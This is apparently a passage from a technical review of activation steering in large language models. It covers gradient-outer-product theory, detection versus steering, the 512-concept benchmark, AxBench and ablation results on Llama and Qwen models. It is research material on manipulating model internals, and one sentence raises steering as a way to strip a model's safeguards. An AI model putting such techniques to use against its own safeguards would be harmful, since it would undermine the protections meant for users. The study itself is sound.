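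*Enhancements of nonparametric generalized likelihood ratio test* (2015) credits the outer-product-of-gradients method to Xia and colleagues in 2002. The hard part is estimating the gradients from noisy data. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (2023) proves that, with $n$ samples, the error of a smoothed version can shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times the data halves it. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) gives a recovery guarantee for kernel regression, the type of predictor inside a recursive feature machine.

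These guarantees concern the label $y$, such as whether a prompt had the prefix about marriage, not the words the language model writes next.

### The neural feature ansatz

In an early version of their 2024 *Science* article, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, used the AGOP to describe how neural networks learn. They proposed the neural feature ansatz, an ansatz being an educated guess at the form of an answer. For a layer with weight matrix $W$ in a trained network, it reads

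$$W^\top W \;\propto\; G^{\,q}$$

where $G$ is the AGOP of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. The left side, the Gram matrix of the weights, measures how strongly the layer amplifies each direction, since $u^\top W^\top W u$ is the squared length of $Wu$. The right side measures how strongly the output responds to each direction. If the ansatz holds, training makes each layer amplify the directions that matter most to the final output. The early version had no exponent ($q = 1$), while *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses $q = 1/2$.

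The chain rule shows when this can be true. If $K$ is the AGOP with respect to the layer's output, then

$$G = W^\top K\, W$$

When $K$ is the identity matrix, the ansatz holds exactly with $q = 1$. Otherwise, how accurate it is depends on how well $K$ aligns with $W$. In one trained network, *Feature learning as alignment* (2024) replaced $K$ with a matrix that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, and the correlation between the two sides of the ansatz fell to 0.53.

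The proofs cover narrow cases. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the ansatz for some two-layer linear networks, and for networks in which only the first layer trains, starting from zero, with either one training example or one training step. Their theorem for deep networks with the ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$, assumes that all later layers are random and infinitely wide. Under that assumption the theorem holds for any first-layer weights, so it describes random later layers more than learning. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the ansatz for linear networks with $L$ layers, where the exponent has to be $1/L$.

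The same paper shows that the ansatz can fail in a very small network. The function $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$ needs only two neurons, with $W$ equal to the identity. If the data cover all four quadrants equally, then

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \frac14\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

$G$ has eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, and no positive power makes them equal. Adding a third neuron with weights $(1, 1)$ and no connection to the output makes the ansatz hold exactly, without changing the function the network computes.

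The broader support is empirical. Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks and found a median correlation above 0.85 between the two matrices. To remove two sources of mismatch, they started the first layer near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing. On four tasks with photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was at least 0.97. The *Science* version, *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks*, also reports evidence from convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformer language models.

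Two of the researchers behind the steering method have since described the ansatz as lacking a theoretical basis. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, derived a replacement from the fact that the training loss has zero slope once training has converged:

$$W^\top W = -\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\nabla_h \ell_i)\, h_i^\top$$

Here $h_i$ is the layer's input for example $i$, $\ell_i$ is the loss on that example, and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They also built a case in which the ansatz fails badly. The network learns $0.02\,x_1x_2 + x_3x_4$, but almost every training input is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, where only the first two inputs affect the output. The AGOP concentrates on those two inputs, while most of the weights are used to compute the much larger term $x_3x_4$. The cosine similarity with $W^\top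 W$ was 0.994 for the new formula and below 0.068 for the AGOP.

The recursive feature machine can work even if the ansatz is false. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues replaced the AGOP update with their own formula, average accuracy on 120 tabular datasets was 85.22%, compared with 85.10% with the AGOP and 83.71% without reweighting.

Even if the ansatz held exactly, it would not explain steering, because it concerns the gradients of the network itself, whereas a concept vector comes from the gradients of a separate probe. We would know which directions the layers of Llama 3.1 8B amplify, for example, but not whether a probe for fear of marriage finds one of them.

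### The gap between detecting and steering

A predictor can depend on the wrong feature. In one experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a gold star to pictures of trucks and a black star to pictures of planes, then trained a network to tell them apart. The AGOP showed that the network relied on the star alone. Painting a gold star on a plane would change the network's answer, but it wouldn't produce a picture of a truck. Similarly, a concept vector could represent a by-product of the concept that is easy to detect but has no effect on the model's writing.

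Beaglehole and colleagues give a counterexample in which the data contain no such shortcut. Two classes, such as English and Chinese sentences, form long, parallel clouds of points in activation space. A straight line separates the clouds, and a single shift maps each sentence to its translation. That shift runs mostly along the clouds rather than across the gap between them.

To put numbers on this, let the English sentences have activations $(t, 0)$, with $t$ between −10 and 10, and let translation add $(4, 1)$. The Chinese sentences then have activations $(t + 4, 1)$. The second entry alone tells the languages apart perfectly, so the detection vector is $(0, 1)$. Adding it gives the following results:

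| English sentence | Its translation | English sentence plus $(0, 1)$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4, 0)$ | $(8, 1)$ | $(4, 1)$ | Translation of the sentence at $(0, 0)$ |
| $(0, 0)$ | $(4, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | Translation of the sentence at $(-4, 0)$ |
| $(-8, 0)$ | $(-4, 1)$ | $(-8, 1)$ | Outside the range of Chinese sentences |

The detection vector moves most sentences into Chinese, but it changes their meaning. The true steering direction would make a poor detector because the projections of English and Chinese sentences onto it overlap heavily, ranging from −9.7 to 9.7 for English and from −5.6 to 13.8 for Chinese. The cosine similarity between the two directions is only 0.24.

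Linear regression would return $(0, 1)$ here, and a recursive feature machine should approach the same answer, because the label depends only on the second entry. Difference in means would return $(4, 1)$, the correct shift, as long as both sets contained the same sentences. The counterexample therefore favors difference in means, the simplest method, but results on real models are mixed. Difference in means steered better than a logistic probe in *AxBench*, but Beaglehole and colleagues found that it did worse than the regression methods and the recursive feature machine at turning Python into JavaScript.

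High detection accuracy doesn't guarantee a sensible AGOP either. Tansley and colleagues give a function that, with one constant filled in, is $0.1\cos(100x_1) + x_2$. It never differs from $x_2$ by more than 0.1, so the two would detect almost equally well. But the cosine term is steep enough to change the top eigenvector from $(0, 1)$ to $(1, 0)$. The penalty in kernel ridge regression makes such oscillations less likely but doesn't rule them out.

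We can write the gap in one line. Let $S(a)$ be the language model's log-odds of continuing in Chinese rather than English from activation $a$. For a small coefficient $\varepsilon$ and a concept vector $c$,

$$S(a + \varepsilon c) - S(a) \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, \nabla S(a) \cdot c$$

Steering requires $c$ to align with $\nabla S$, which depends on the later blocks of the language model, whereas a recursive feature machine computes $c$ to align with the gradients of the probe. There is some reason to expect the two directions to overlap, because the later blocks also have to distinguish English from Chinese to continue in the right language. But many directions can separate two languages, and the blocks may use a different one from the probe. Beaglehole and colleagues call the link between detection and steering "a fundamental open question".

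### Steering as a change of weights

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put steering and fine-tuning into one formula. A layer computes $Wh + b$ from its input $h$, and every method they consider changes this to

$$(W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Fine-tuning can change both $W$ and $b$, LoRA changes $W$ in a restricted way, and steering changes only $b$. Steering therefore adds the same vector for every input. The formula lets us compare the methods, but it holds for any vector, including one that doesn't steer the model usefully.

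Their measurements tell us more. For each question they take two matching answers, one with the concept (probability $P_+$) and one without it ($P_-$), and compute

$$\text{preference} = \log\frac{P_+}{P_-}, \qquad \text{utility} = \log\frac{P_+ + P_-}{1 - P_+ - P_-}$$

Suppose a model gives a positive restaurant review a probability of 0.03 and a matching negative one 0.01. If steering changes these to 0.01 and 0.001, preference for the positive review rises from 1.10 to 2.30, but utility falls from −3.18 to −4.50. Utility is a crude measure of competence, since it also falls when probability shifts to a good review in different words.

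In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose roughly in a straight line for small coefficients, then bent and levelled off, while utility peaked near zero and fell on both sides. Xu and colleagues explain this by supposing that normal activations lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface inside activation space, and that later layers handle activations less reliably the further they are from it. With $\varepsilon$ as the coefficient, their model of preference is

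$$\text{preference}(\varepsilon) = (\beta + \kappa\,\varepsilon)\,D(\varepsilon) + b_0, \qquad \kappa = \omega \cdot v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector, $\omega$ is the direction the model uses for the preference, $\beta$ and $b_0$ are constants, and $D$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the activation leaves the manifold. The slope $\kappa$ plays the same role as $\nabla S \cdot c$ above.

The curves fit well, with $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.95 in most settings. This is weak support for the explanation, because each curve has nine adjustable constants, including three in $D$ on each side of zero. A curve that flexible would fit a smooth response whether or not a manifold was responsible.

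The model also doesn't explain why a vector computed from labelled activations should have a large $\kappa$, and sometimes such a vector doesn't seem to have one. On a test of psychopathic tendencies, the difference-in-means vector moved Gemma 2 9B only from 50% to 53%, while vectors trained through the language model at the same layer reached 97 to 99%. The layer therefore had a direction that steered, but averaging the labelled activations didn't find it. Xu and colleagues didn't test vectors from a recursive feature machine.

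### Curved representations

Some models represent the days of the week on a circle, and pushing an activation in a straight line can take it off that manifold. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* describes tests on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday. The activations for the seven answers form a rough circle, and so do the model's output probabilities, with neighbouring days getting similar distributions. Moving an activation around the circle shifted the answer one day at a time, while pushing it in a straight line produced words that weren't days.

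On a circle of radius 1 with Monday at $(1, 0)$, Thursday is at about $(-0.90, 0.43)$. Halfway along the straight line between them, the activation is at $(0.05, 0.22)$, only 0.22 from the centre. Its direction is still between Tuesday and Wednesday, but it is so weak that the model could plausibly output other words.

The paper behind the post, *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), reports that distances along the manifold of activations match distances between the resulting output distributions. It attributes the brittleness and side effects of ordinary steering to the assumption that the space is flat. The match between distances comes closest to explaining why moving activations changes behaviour in an orderly way, though the paper does not explain where the shared geometry comes from. The result concerns movement along the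 manifold, so in the example of English and Chinese it would support the shift $(4, 1)$, which takes real sentences to real sentences, but not the detection vector.

### Predictions that could fail

The neural feature ansatz makes no prediction about steering, but the other accounts do. If steering depends on $\nabla S \cdot c$, this product should predict which of several equally accurate detectors steers best. Computing it takes one backward pass through the language model per prompt. If the product ranked the detectors incorrectly at the coefficients experimenters use, the straight-line approximation would have little practical value.

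The counterexample suggests correcting a detection vector by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of the activations, which describes how their entries vary together. This turns $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0.25)$, the direction of the true shift. For linear regression without a penalty, the correction always recovers the difference in means, but for a recursive feature machine it would usually give a new vector. If corrected vectors steered no better than the originals across many concepts, the counterexample would describe real models poorly.

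The manifold account predicts that if two vectors increase preference equally, the one that moves activations further from their usual region will damage the text more. It also predicts that moving the activations back to that region will undo the damage. To test this, an experimenter could move an activation halfway from Monday to Thursday, then move it straight out from the centre until it is back on the circle. The model should then answer Tuesday or Wednesday. If it still produced words that weren't days, something other than leaving the circle would be causing the error.

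## The 512-concept experiment

Theory cannot yet predict whether a vector learned by classification will steer a model, so researchers have to test many concepts and count the successes. Beaglehole and colleagues added such a test in the May 2025 revision of their paper. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate 512 concepts and the training data for them. The concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each: things people fear, fields of expertise, moods, places people love, and personas such as Albert Einstein. The fears include marriage, insects and buttons, according to MIT News.

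The revised text covers Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Davarmanesh and colleagues later reused the concepts, training data, questions and judge. Their paper restates the procedure in an appendix and gives scores for each method.

### From training prompts to a score

The 400 training prompts for fear of bacteria follow the same pattern as those for fear of marriage, except that the prefix is an instruction to personify someone who is afraid of bacteria. The recursive feature machine turns these prompts into one concept vector per block.

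The experimenter then removes the prefix, adds the vectors at every block except the first, and asks the same five questions for every fear. One asks what the scariest thing in the world is, and another asks what a film villain based on the model's worst fear would be like. Each question asks for an answer of 20 words or fewer. Llama 3.1 8B answers each one at six control coefficients between 0.55 and 0.8, giving 30 answers per concept and 15,360 for the whole benchmark.

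GPT-4o judges each answer, giving it 1 if it expresses the concept and 0 if it doesn't. For each question, only the best of the six verdicts counts:

$$s_c = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{q=1}^{5}\,\max_{\varepsilon}\; J_c(q,\varepsilon)$$

Here $J_c(q,\varepsilon)$ is the verdict on the answer to question $q$ at coefficient $\varepsilon$, and $s_c$ is the score for concept $c$. The score for a class is the average over its concepts, and the overall score is the average over the five classes.

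Davarmanesh and colleagues report two answers to the question about the scariest thing. With the vector from the original recipe, Llama 3.1 8B described being trapped in an endless nightmare, which has nothing to do with bacteria. With a vector from other tokens, it named tapeworms in contaminated water. They present the second answer as an improvement, and it is closer, but tapeworms are animals, not bacteria. A strict judge would give both answers 0, though a lenient one would pass the second.

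The paper describes a score of 49.3% as the share of concepts that steering reached, but the formula gives the average share of questions passed. A score near 50% could mean that half the concepts passed all five questions, or that every concept passed two or three.

### Results by method

Davarmanesh and colleagues ran all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B with the original yes-or-no labels. The scores below use activations from the same token that Beaglehole and colleagues used, a formatting marker near the end of the prompt.

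| Method | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machine | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Logistic regression | 8.3% | 20.6% | 48.3% | 47.6% | 98.2% | 44.6% |
| Difference in means | 5.9% | 15.4% | 48.9% | 43.1% | 97.1% | 42.1% |
| Principal component analysis | 4.6% | 14.8% | 47.4% | 41.8% | 95.7% | 40.9% |
| Linear regression | 6.9% | 15.6% | 45.2% | 37.5% | 95.9% | 40.2% |

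The recursive feature machine performs best, 4.7 points ahead of logistic regression, and almost all of its lead comes from personas and experts. The class of concept matters far more than the method, since every method steers nearly all the moods and hardly any of the fears. The choice of token also matters more than the method. Across four fixed tokens, the recursive feature machine's average ranges from 26.6% to 61.3%.

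The comparison is fair in holding the data, blocks and judge constant, but its choice of coefficients is weaker. For Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no labels, the paper lists one set of six coefficients, taken from the earlier work on the recursive feature machine and apparently used for all five methods. This could matter because *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) found that, on two small models, a probe's vector needed a coefficient roughly 20 times as large as the difference-in-means vector did to have a comparable effect. Scaling every vector to length one, as Davarmanesh and colleagues do, may remove some of that difference, but a range that suits one method could still be too weak or too strong for another. Testing each method with its own range would show how much of the 4.7 points remains.

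### Are newer and larger models more steerable?

Beaglehole and colleagues concluded in the revised text that newer and larger models are more steerable. If that were generally true, the risk of someone using steering to remove a model's safeguards would grow with each generation. But the experiment included only three models, so the evidence on size is a single comparison, between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. The evidence on newness is also a single comparison, between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, both of which Meta released in the same year.

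The order changes with the method. For all the next scores, Davarmanesh and colleagues used the recursive feature machine and chose the token separately at each block. The graded labels are those based on attention to the prefix.

| Model | Yes-or-no labels | Graded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 83.0% |

With yes-or-no labels, Llama 3.1 70B scores higher than both Llama 3.1 8B and the newer 70B model. With graded labels, the 8B model scores highest and Llama 3.1 70B lowest. Tripling the training data raised the 70B models' graded scores to 84.3% and 85.9%, still well below the 8B model's.

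Using a fixed token may have produced much of the original pattern. For Llama 3.1 8B, changing only the token raised the score from 49.3% to 78.2%, about 5 points below Llama 3.1 70B. The smaller model therefore had usable directions, but it scored low under the first recipe because the experimenters had looked for them at an unsuitable token.

The coefficients could also favour one model over another. The six values for the 8B model ran from 0.55 to 0.8, so the largest was 45% above the smallest. Those for the 70B models ran from 0.40 to 0.45, a difference of only 12.5%. A wide range is more likely to include a strength that works, but closely spaced values are less likely to miss a narrow range of useful strengths. We can't tell which effect was larger without a much finer and wider search on each model.

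Work on other model families gives limited support to the claim about model size. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) covers 23 families of concepts in Pythia, a series of open models trained at several sizes. The number of steerable concept families rose from 5 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 2.8 billion, and was still 9 at 6.9 billion. The average effect of steering on the target word's probability grew about 3.4-fold over the whole range and also levelled off at 2.8 billion. The count is less direct evidence than the change in probability, because it depends on applying a threshold of 0.1 to a linear score that predicts steering.

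In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that using a larger model improved prompting much more than difference in means. From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B, the prompting score rose from about 0.71 to 1.07, while the difference-in-means score, taken at the better of the two blocks tested in each model, rose only from 0.297 to 0.322.

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* offers some informal evidence in the other direction. It reports that larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer that steering was meant to produce. It also points to signs that Llama 3.3 70B can recover from steering, and calls for better experiments on larger models. A model that is hard to steer into a false answer might still be easy to steer into a mood, so the post doesn't contradict the 512-concept scores, but it does suggest that steerability depends on what the steering is for.

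The evidence suggests that very small models are harder to steer. Above about 8 billion parameters, the differences between recipes are as large as the differences between models.

### How much the best coefficient helps

Counting the best of six answers makes success easier. If each answer had a one-in-ten chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the six passed would be

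$$1 - 0.9^6 \approx 0.47$$

A vector that worked one time in ten would then score 47%. Real answers at neighbouring coefficients resemble each other, so the inflation should be smaller. But someone using the vector would have to choose a coefficient before seeing the answers, and would do worse than the benchmark score suggests. Choosing the best coefficient for each question, as the paper does, is also more generous than choosing one for each concept, because the vector for fear of bacteria could pass one question at 0.55 and the next at 0.8.

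A check by Davarmanesh and colleagues partly eases this concern. They extended the coefficients for yes-or-no labels on Llama 3.1 8B to match the ten values used for graded labels, from 0.55 to 1. The average stayed at 78%, so extra attempts at higher strengths didn't explain why graded labels did better, but the check doesn't show how far the score would fall with a single coefficient.

The same check gives a rough idea of the noise. The longer list contains all six original coefficients, so taking the maximum should never have lowered a score. Yet the score for places fell from 78% to 73%, and the score for experts from 79% to 77%. Some part of the procedure, such as sampling or judging the answers, must have given different results the second time. Noise of this size could explain the recursive feature machine's 2-point lead over logistic regression on fears, but probably not its 14-point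 lead on personas.

A fairer procedure would be to choose the coefficient using some questions and score the answers to others. Each class has five questions, so an experimenter could use three to choose the coefficient and two to test it, without writing new questions.

### What the judge can miss

Some answers express a concept without any steering. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* gives the example of a formal, academic tone when the prompt asks for a summary of an academic paper. Its judge counted such unsteered answers as successes.

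This probably inflates the 512-concept scores more for some classes than for others. When asked which skill it would like to master instantly, Llama 3.1 8B steered with one Copenhagen vector answered Danish, so that it could chat with the locals. Steering is almost certainly the reason, since the unsteered model would be very unlikely to mention Copenhagen. But a chatbot may well sound cheerful without steering when asked how it feels today, so the 99% score for moods needs a comparison with unsteered answers to the same questions. Subtracting each concept's unsteered score would correct for this.

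GPT-4o also generated the concepts and training data, then judged the results. Concepts that GPT-4o produces readily may be easier to steer than concepts people choose for a purpose. GPT-4o and the steered model may also reproduce the same stereotype of how a demographer or an aesthetician talks. These problems weaken the absolute scores more than the comparison of methods, because all five methods have the same judge and Llama writes all the answers. People could rate a few hundred answers to check whether their ratings agree with GPT-4o's.

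The larger problem is that the judge checks only whether the concept is present, with no separate score for fluency, relevance or accuracy. This can hide flaws in the class of experts. Steered to be a theoretical physicist, Llama 3.1 8B wrote of unravelling "dark matter's quantum entanglement". Steered to be a number theorist, it produced a question about the asymptotic growth of a zero of the Riemann zeta function, although a zero is a fixed number. Both answers sound like the right kind of expert. A high score for experts therefore shows that steering changes the subject and vocabulary, but is little evidence of knowledge.

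Steering can do more damage in longer answers, several of which Beaglehole and colleagues reproduce in the first version of their paper. When Llama 3.1 8B was steered towards Republican views, its paragraph about illegal immigration began clearly but ended in a string of vague, loosely connected clauses. When it was steered towards the river sense of "bank", its answer was fluent, relevant and expressed the concept, but falsely described a teller as someone who studies the environment. The limit of 20 words makes it easier to test hundreds of concepts, but it also makes the loss of coherence in the first example harder to see.

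Davarmanesh and colleagues generally included coefficients high enough to garble the text, so some of the answers that count towards the score may be partly garbled. If a garbled answer names bacteria and the judge accepts it, the question counts as a success. Reporting how many of the accepted answers were also fluent would show how often this happens.

### AxBench

*AxBench*, which Wu and colleagues released in early 2025, avoids several of these problems and reports much less favourable results for steering. Its 500 concepts come from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that include it, and the training data also contain 72 ordinary responses from the model itself. To test steering, the experimenters add a vector at one block, at 14 strengths, while the model answers ten general instructions. They use five instructions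 to choose the strength and the other five to score steering at that strength.

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the judge's scores for the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$):

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets a combined score of 1.5. If any of the three scores is 0, the combined score is 0. An answer that mentions bacteria but doesn't address the question would pass in the 512-concept experiment but score 0 here.

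| | 512-concept experiment | *AxBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | Fears, experts, moods, places, personas | Labels of sparse-autoencoder features |
| Models | Three Llama models, 8B and 70B | Gemma 2 2B and 9B |
| Training data per concept | 400 prompts | 144 instructions with responses |
| Blocks steered | All but the first | One |
| Test prompts | Five questions suited to the class | Ten general instructions |
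| Length of answers | 20 words | Up to 128 tokens |
| Choice of strength | Best answer to each test question | Best on separate instructions |
| What the judge scores | Presence of the concept | Concept, relevance and fluency |

Prompting's lead over every steering method also shows in individual concepts. Wu and colleagues compared each method with sparse autoencoders on each concept. Prompting won 94.5% of the comparisons and difference in means won 58.7%, counting a tie as half a win. The steering method closest to prompting was ReFT-r1, which they introduced and which trains a single vector through the language model for both detection and steering. It scored 0.633 at one block of Gemma 2 2B, close to prompting's 0.698, but its best score on Gemma 2 9B was 0.630, far below prompting's 1.075. They didn't test a recursive feature machine.

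Several design differences make *AxBench* harder. A model asked to name the scariest thing in the world will name some fear anyway, so the vector only has to change which one. When the instruction is unrelated to the concept, the model has to work the concept in and still do what the user asked. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticises *AxBench* for not tailoring its test prompts to the concepts. Tailored prompts would better show whether a model can express a concept at all, but general prompts are a better test for someone who wants the concept in every answer. General prompts are also where prompting has shown its advantage.

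An objection in the same critique is that the concepts come from descriptions of autoencoder features rather than definitions of behaviour. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these labels often describe particular tokens and miss broader ideas, which probably lowers the steering scores. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* found that surface features, such as emoji use or punctuation style, were consistently harder to steer than more abstract concepts. The 512 concepts include no such surface features, so we should expect even the same method to score higher on them.

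The scores from the 512-concept experiment compare steering methods only with each other, so they don't contradict the advantage over prompting that Beaglehole and colleagues report on a different task, translating code. A prompting score would be easy to add, since the training data already contains the prefix that tells the model to personify someone afraid of bacteria. Prompting would probably do very well, because the steering method depends on that prefix changing the activations in a way that represents the fear. For most of these concepts, then, the vector reproduces what a prompt can already do.

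Later work has narrowed the gap on *AxBench*-style tests but hasn't changed the ranking. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a project that steered Llama 3.1 8B towards talking about the Eiffel Tower, got better results from a sparse autoencoder than *AxBench* would suggest, as Jørgensen and Hansen did with their relabelled features. It held the feature at a fixed value instead of adding a vector, which made the concept appear more often without making the text less fluent. Wu and colleagues had found no such benefit on Gemma. Steering several features at once helped only slightly more than steering one good feature, and a plain instruction in the system prompt still worked better than either.

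## Experiments that vary one choice at a time

When a concept vector fails to change a model's answers, either the model has no usable direction for the concept or the experimenter searched for it the wrong way. We can't tell which from a single benchmark score. To find out, Davarmanesh and colleagues changed one step of the method at a time, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B, while keeping the 512 concepts, the questions and the judge the same.

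### Which token to read

A chat prompt ends with a few formatting tokens that cue the model to start its answer. In Llama's format, these are a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. All four come after the user's message, so each can carry information from the whole message. The scores below, from recursive feature machines trained on yes-or-no labels, show that the four tokens still don't work equally well.

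| Token | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

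Beaglehole and colleagues read the activation at the closing marker, which gives 10.3% for fears. Reading it two tokens earlier gives 74.5%. The opening marker works best for fears and places, and the closing marker for personas, experts and moods. Someone who chose the token by testing moods would have picked the closing marker, and might have concluded that steering can't make this model express fears.

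The best token may also differ between blocks. Four options at each of 32 blocks give $4^{32}$ combinations, about 18 billion billion, so nobody can test them all. Davarmanesh and colleagues use a rule instead. At each block $\ell$, they read the token that pays the most attention to the prefix:

$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t}\; \max_{i} \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} W^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(i)$$

Here $t$ ranges over the four formatting tokens and $i$ over the prompts with the prefix. The sum is the share of the token's attention that goes to the prefix. Suppose this share is 0.5 on one prompt and 0.1 on all the others for the opening marker, and 0.3 on every prompt for the closing marker. The rule picks the opening marker because it compares only each token's highest value across the prompts.

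The rule can be applied without generating any steered answers, and it raised the average from 49.3% to 78.2%. Some of that gain comes from using different tokens for different classes, but picking the best fixed token for each class in hindsight would give an average of only 73.5%. The rule's advantage over that figure comes entirely from the experts class, which suggests that concepts in this class need different tokens at different blocks.

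Taking the maximum over prompts is harder to justify. When Davarmanesh and colleagues used the average instead, the overall score fell from 78.2% to 73.1%, and the score for places fell from 77.9% to 52.7%. If they chose the maximum because it scored better on these concepts, 78.2% is slightly too high an estimate for new ones. They also tried choosing the token whose activation moved furthest when they added the prefix, but this improved steering less. They suggest that an activation can move for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as the prefix pushing every later token to a new position.

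### Graded labels

The second change was to replace the yes-or-no labels with graded ones, which the paper calls soft labels and which measure how much attention the chosen token pays to the prefix. Each block has its own labels, because the chosen token and its attention weights differ from block to block. On Llama 3.1 8B, with tokens chosen by attention, the change had a large effect:

| | Recursive feature machine, yes-or-no | Recursive feature machine, graded | Linear regression, yes-or-no | Linear regression, graded |
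|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 72.7% | 91.5% | 34.1% | 76.2% |
| Places | 77.9% | 95.6% | 31.0% | 84.2% |
| Personas | 62.7% | 93.6% | 39.6% | 80.0% |
| Experts | 78.6% | 96.5% | 52.7% | 81.2% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 96.9% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
| Average | 78.2% | 94.8% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

Linear regression with graded labels beats the recursive feature machine without them, so the labels mattered more than the choice between these two methods. Difference in means could also use graded labels if each activation were weighted by its label when averaging. Davarmanesh and colleagues don't report this test, which would help show how much of the 94.8% depends on the recursive feature machine.

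In one example, a model steered toward a fear of mushrooms had to describe the form a fear would take if it visited in the night. With yes-or-no labels it described a snake, and with graded labels it described a mushroom. Other answers are harder to score. When steered to love the city of Columbus, the model wrote about wanting to become "a master explorer" who discovers Columbus's hidden routes, which seems to confuse the city with Christopher Columbus.

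The benefit of graded labels is less clear on larger models. With the original 400 prompts, they lowered the score of Llama 3.1 70B on every class, including experts, where it fell from 87.5% to 70.0%. With three times the data, graded labels scored only 0.9 points higher than yes-or-no labels, with better results on fears, places and experts but worse ones on personas and moods. Davarmanesh and colleagues write that the extra data made yes-or-no labels perform worse, as we would expect if those labels hide real differences between prompts. But the score fell only on Llama 3.3 70B, from 74.7% to 72.1%, and rose slightly on Llama 3.1 70B.

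They report gains from graded labels on Qwen2.5 14B and 32B as well, though their sample answers include clear failures. When they steered the 14B model to love Bogotá, and separately Cairo, it named Hangzhou as its favourite place both times. Hangzhou is the home of Alibaba, which develops Qwen, so the model may give a similar answer without steering.

### Which blocks to steer

Davarmanesh and colleagues also tried to identify the blocks worth steering. They used a permutation test, which checks whether the chosen token attends to the prefix more than chance would predict. Each block computes attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. For one head and one prompt, let $S$ be the attention from the chosen token to the prefix. The test shuffles the token's attention weights among the earlier tokens 500 times, and recomputes the prefix's total as $S^{(m)}$ after each shuffle:

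$$p = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{m=1}^{500} \mathbf{1}\big[S^{(m)} \ge S\big]$$

The result $p$ is the share of shuffles in which the prefix receives at least as much attention as it actually did, and it counts as significant below 0.01. The shuffle leaves out the token itself and the first token of the prompt, because the first token tends to receive a lot of attention whatever the text is. If the prefix makes up three of the 20 shuffled tokens and holds the three largest weights, only one random arrangement in 1,140 would give it as much attention, so the result would almost certainly be significant.

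A block's "concept enrichment score" is the share of heads and prompts with a significant result. On 25 concepts, five from each class, steering the blocks with the highest scores worked much better than steering those with the lowest. But on Llama 3.1 8B, steering all the blocks worked best. On Llama 3.3 70B, steering about 70 of the 80 blocks worked best, and steering about half worked nearly as well. Block selection therefore contributed nothing to the 94.8% on Llama 3.1 8B. The new tokens added 28.9 points to the original 49.3%, and the graded labels added the other 16.6.

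The scores show where the chosen tokens attend to the prefix. In Llama 3.1 8B, this happens mostly in blocks 5 to 20. In Llama 3.3 70B, the high scores for places and personas fall in two clusters, roughly blocks 10 to 40 and 65 to 75, while in the Qwen models the high scores come near the final block. A concept can still be present in a block with a low score, because the residual stream can carry it forward after the token has stopped attending to the prefix.

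### The recursive feature machine against simpler methods

At the closing marker, the recursive feature machine led logistic regression by 4.7 points. The lead changes with the token. The averages below are for Llama 3.1 8B with yes-or-no labels:

| Token | Recursive feature machine | Logistic regression | Difference in means | Principal component analysis | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
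| Opening marker | 61.3% | 55.1% | 49.4% | 49.1% | 34.2% |
| "assistant" | 26.6% | 26.8% | 24.3% | 24.2% | 27.3% |
| Line break | 39.9% | 41.5% | 40.0% | 39.6% | 34.6% |
| Chosen by attention | 78.2% | 69.7% | 74.4% | 73.8% | 50.8% |

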